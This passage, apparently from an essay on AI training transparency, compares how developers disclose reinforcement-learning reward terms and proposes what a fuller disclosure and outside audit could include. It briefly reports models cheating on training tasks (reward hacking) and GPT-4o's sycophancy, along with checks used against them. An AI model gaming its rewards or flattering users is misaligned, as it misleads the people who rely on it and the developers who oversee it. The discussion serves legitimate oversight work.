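Technical reports on open-weight models tend to give the most detail. The DeepSeek reports give formulas for the length penalty, the language reward and the corrected KL estimator, and *Magistral* gives the exact size of its language bonus. Liu and colleagues could tell from the DeepSeek-V3.2 report that its version of GRPO leaves out the division. Such details let outsiders judge whether a training aid changes the objective, though they would need the training logs to test most of the conditions.

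System cards for closed models focus on how the finished model behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers training data and methods in two short paragraphs, which say that the model learns to reason through reinforcement learning but name no reward terms, penalties, filters or schedules. Elsewhere, the card attributes better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't describe the changes there. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, covers the types and quantities of training data.

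Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's training checks in more detail. Before training, Anthropic looked for tasks the model could cheat on and prompts that didn't match their rewards. It found and fixed numerous problems but missed some and trained on them, and it hasn't measured how well this process works. It also monitored the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, used the same tools to filter supervised fine-tuning data, and used inoculation prompting as a backup. The public version doesn't list the reward terms or their weights.

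The accounts of the goblin habit and of GPT-4o's sycophancy are more specific about individual rewards, but OpenAI published them only after users had noticed the behaviours.

Outside auditors who can only query a model can measure its pass rate and count its habits under different system prompts. Those who have the weights from before and after reinforcement learning can go further. If training reached the optimum of a reward with an ordinary KL penalty, the formula for that optimum implies

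R(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt.

An auditor without access to the reward can compare versions of a response with and without a feature to see which gained more probability during training. This shows what training favoured, but not which term in the objective was responsible, because real training seldom reaches the optimum and earlier stages or other aids may have caused the change.

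A useful disclosure would include the base objective, with the mix of prompts and their weights. For every training aid, it would include the formula, the strength at the start and end of training, and the results of a run without that aid. It would also list the reference model, the values the code normalises together, the number of prompts each filter removed and the share of prompts that came with hints. Separate curves for the base score and each added term would let readers see when they diverged.

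Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Anthropic redacted parts of its report for that reason, but said it would show the full text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. Developers could likewise share exact weights and schedules with external reviewers, and publish a list of the training aids that says whether each one changes the final objective.
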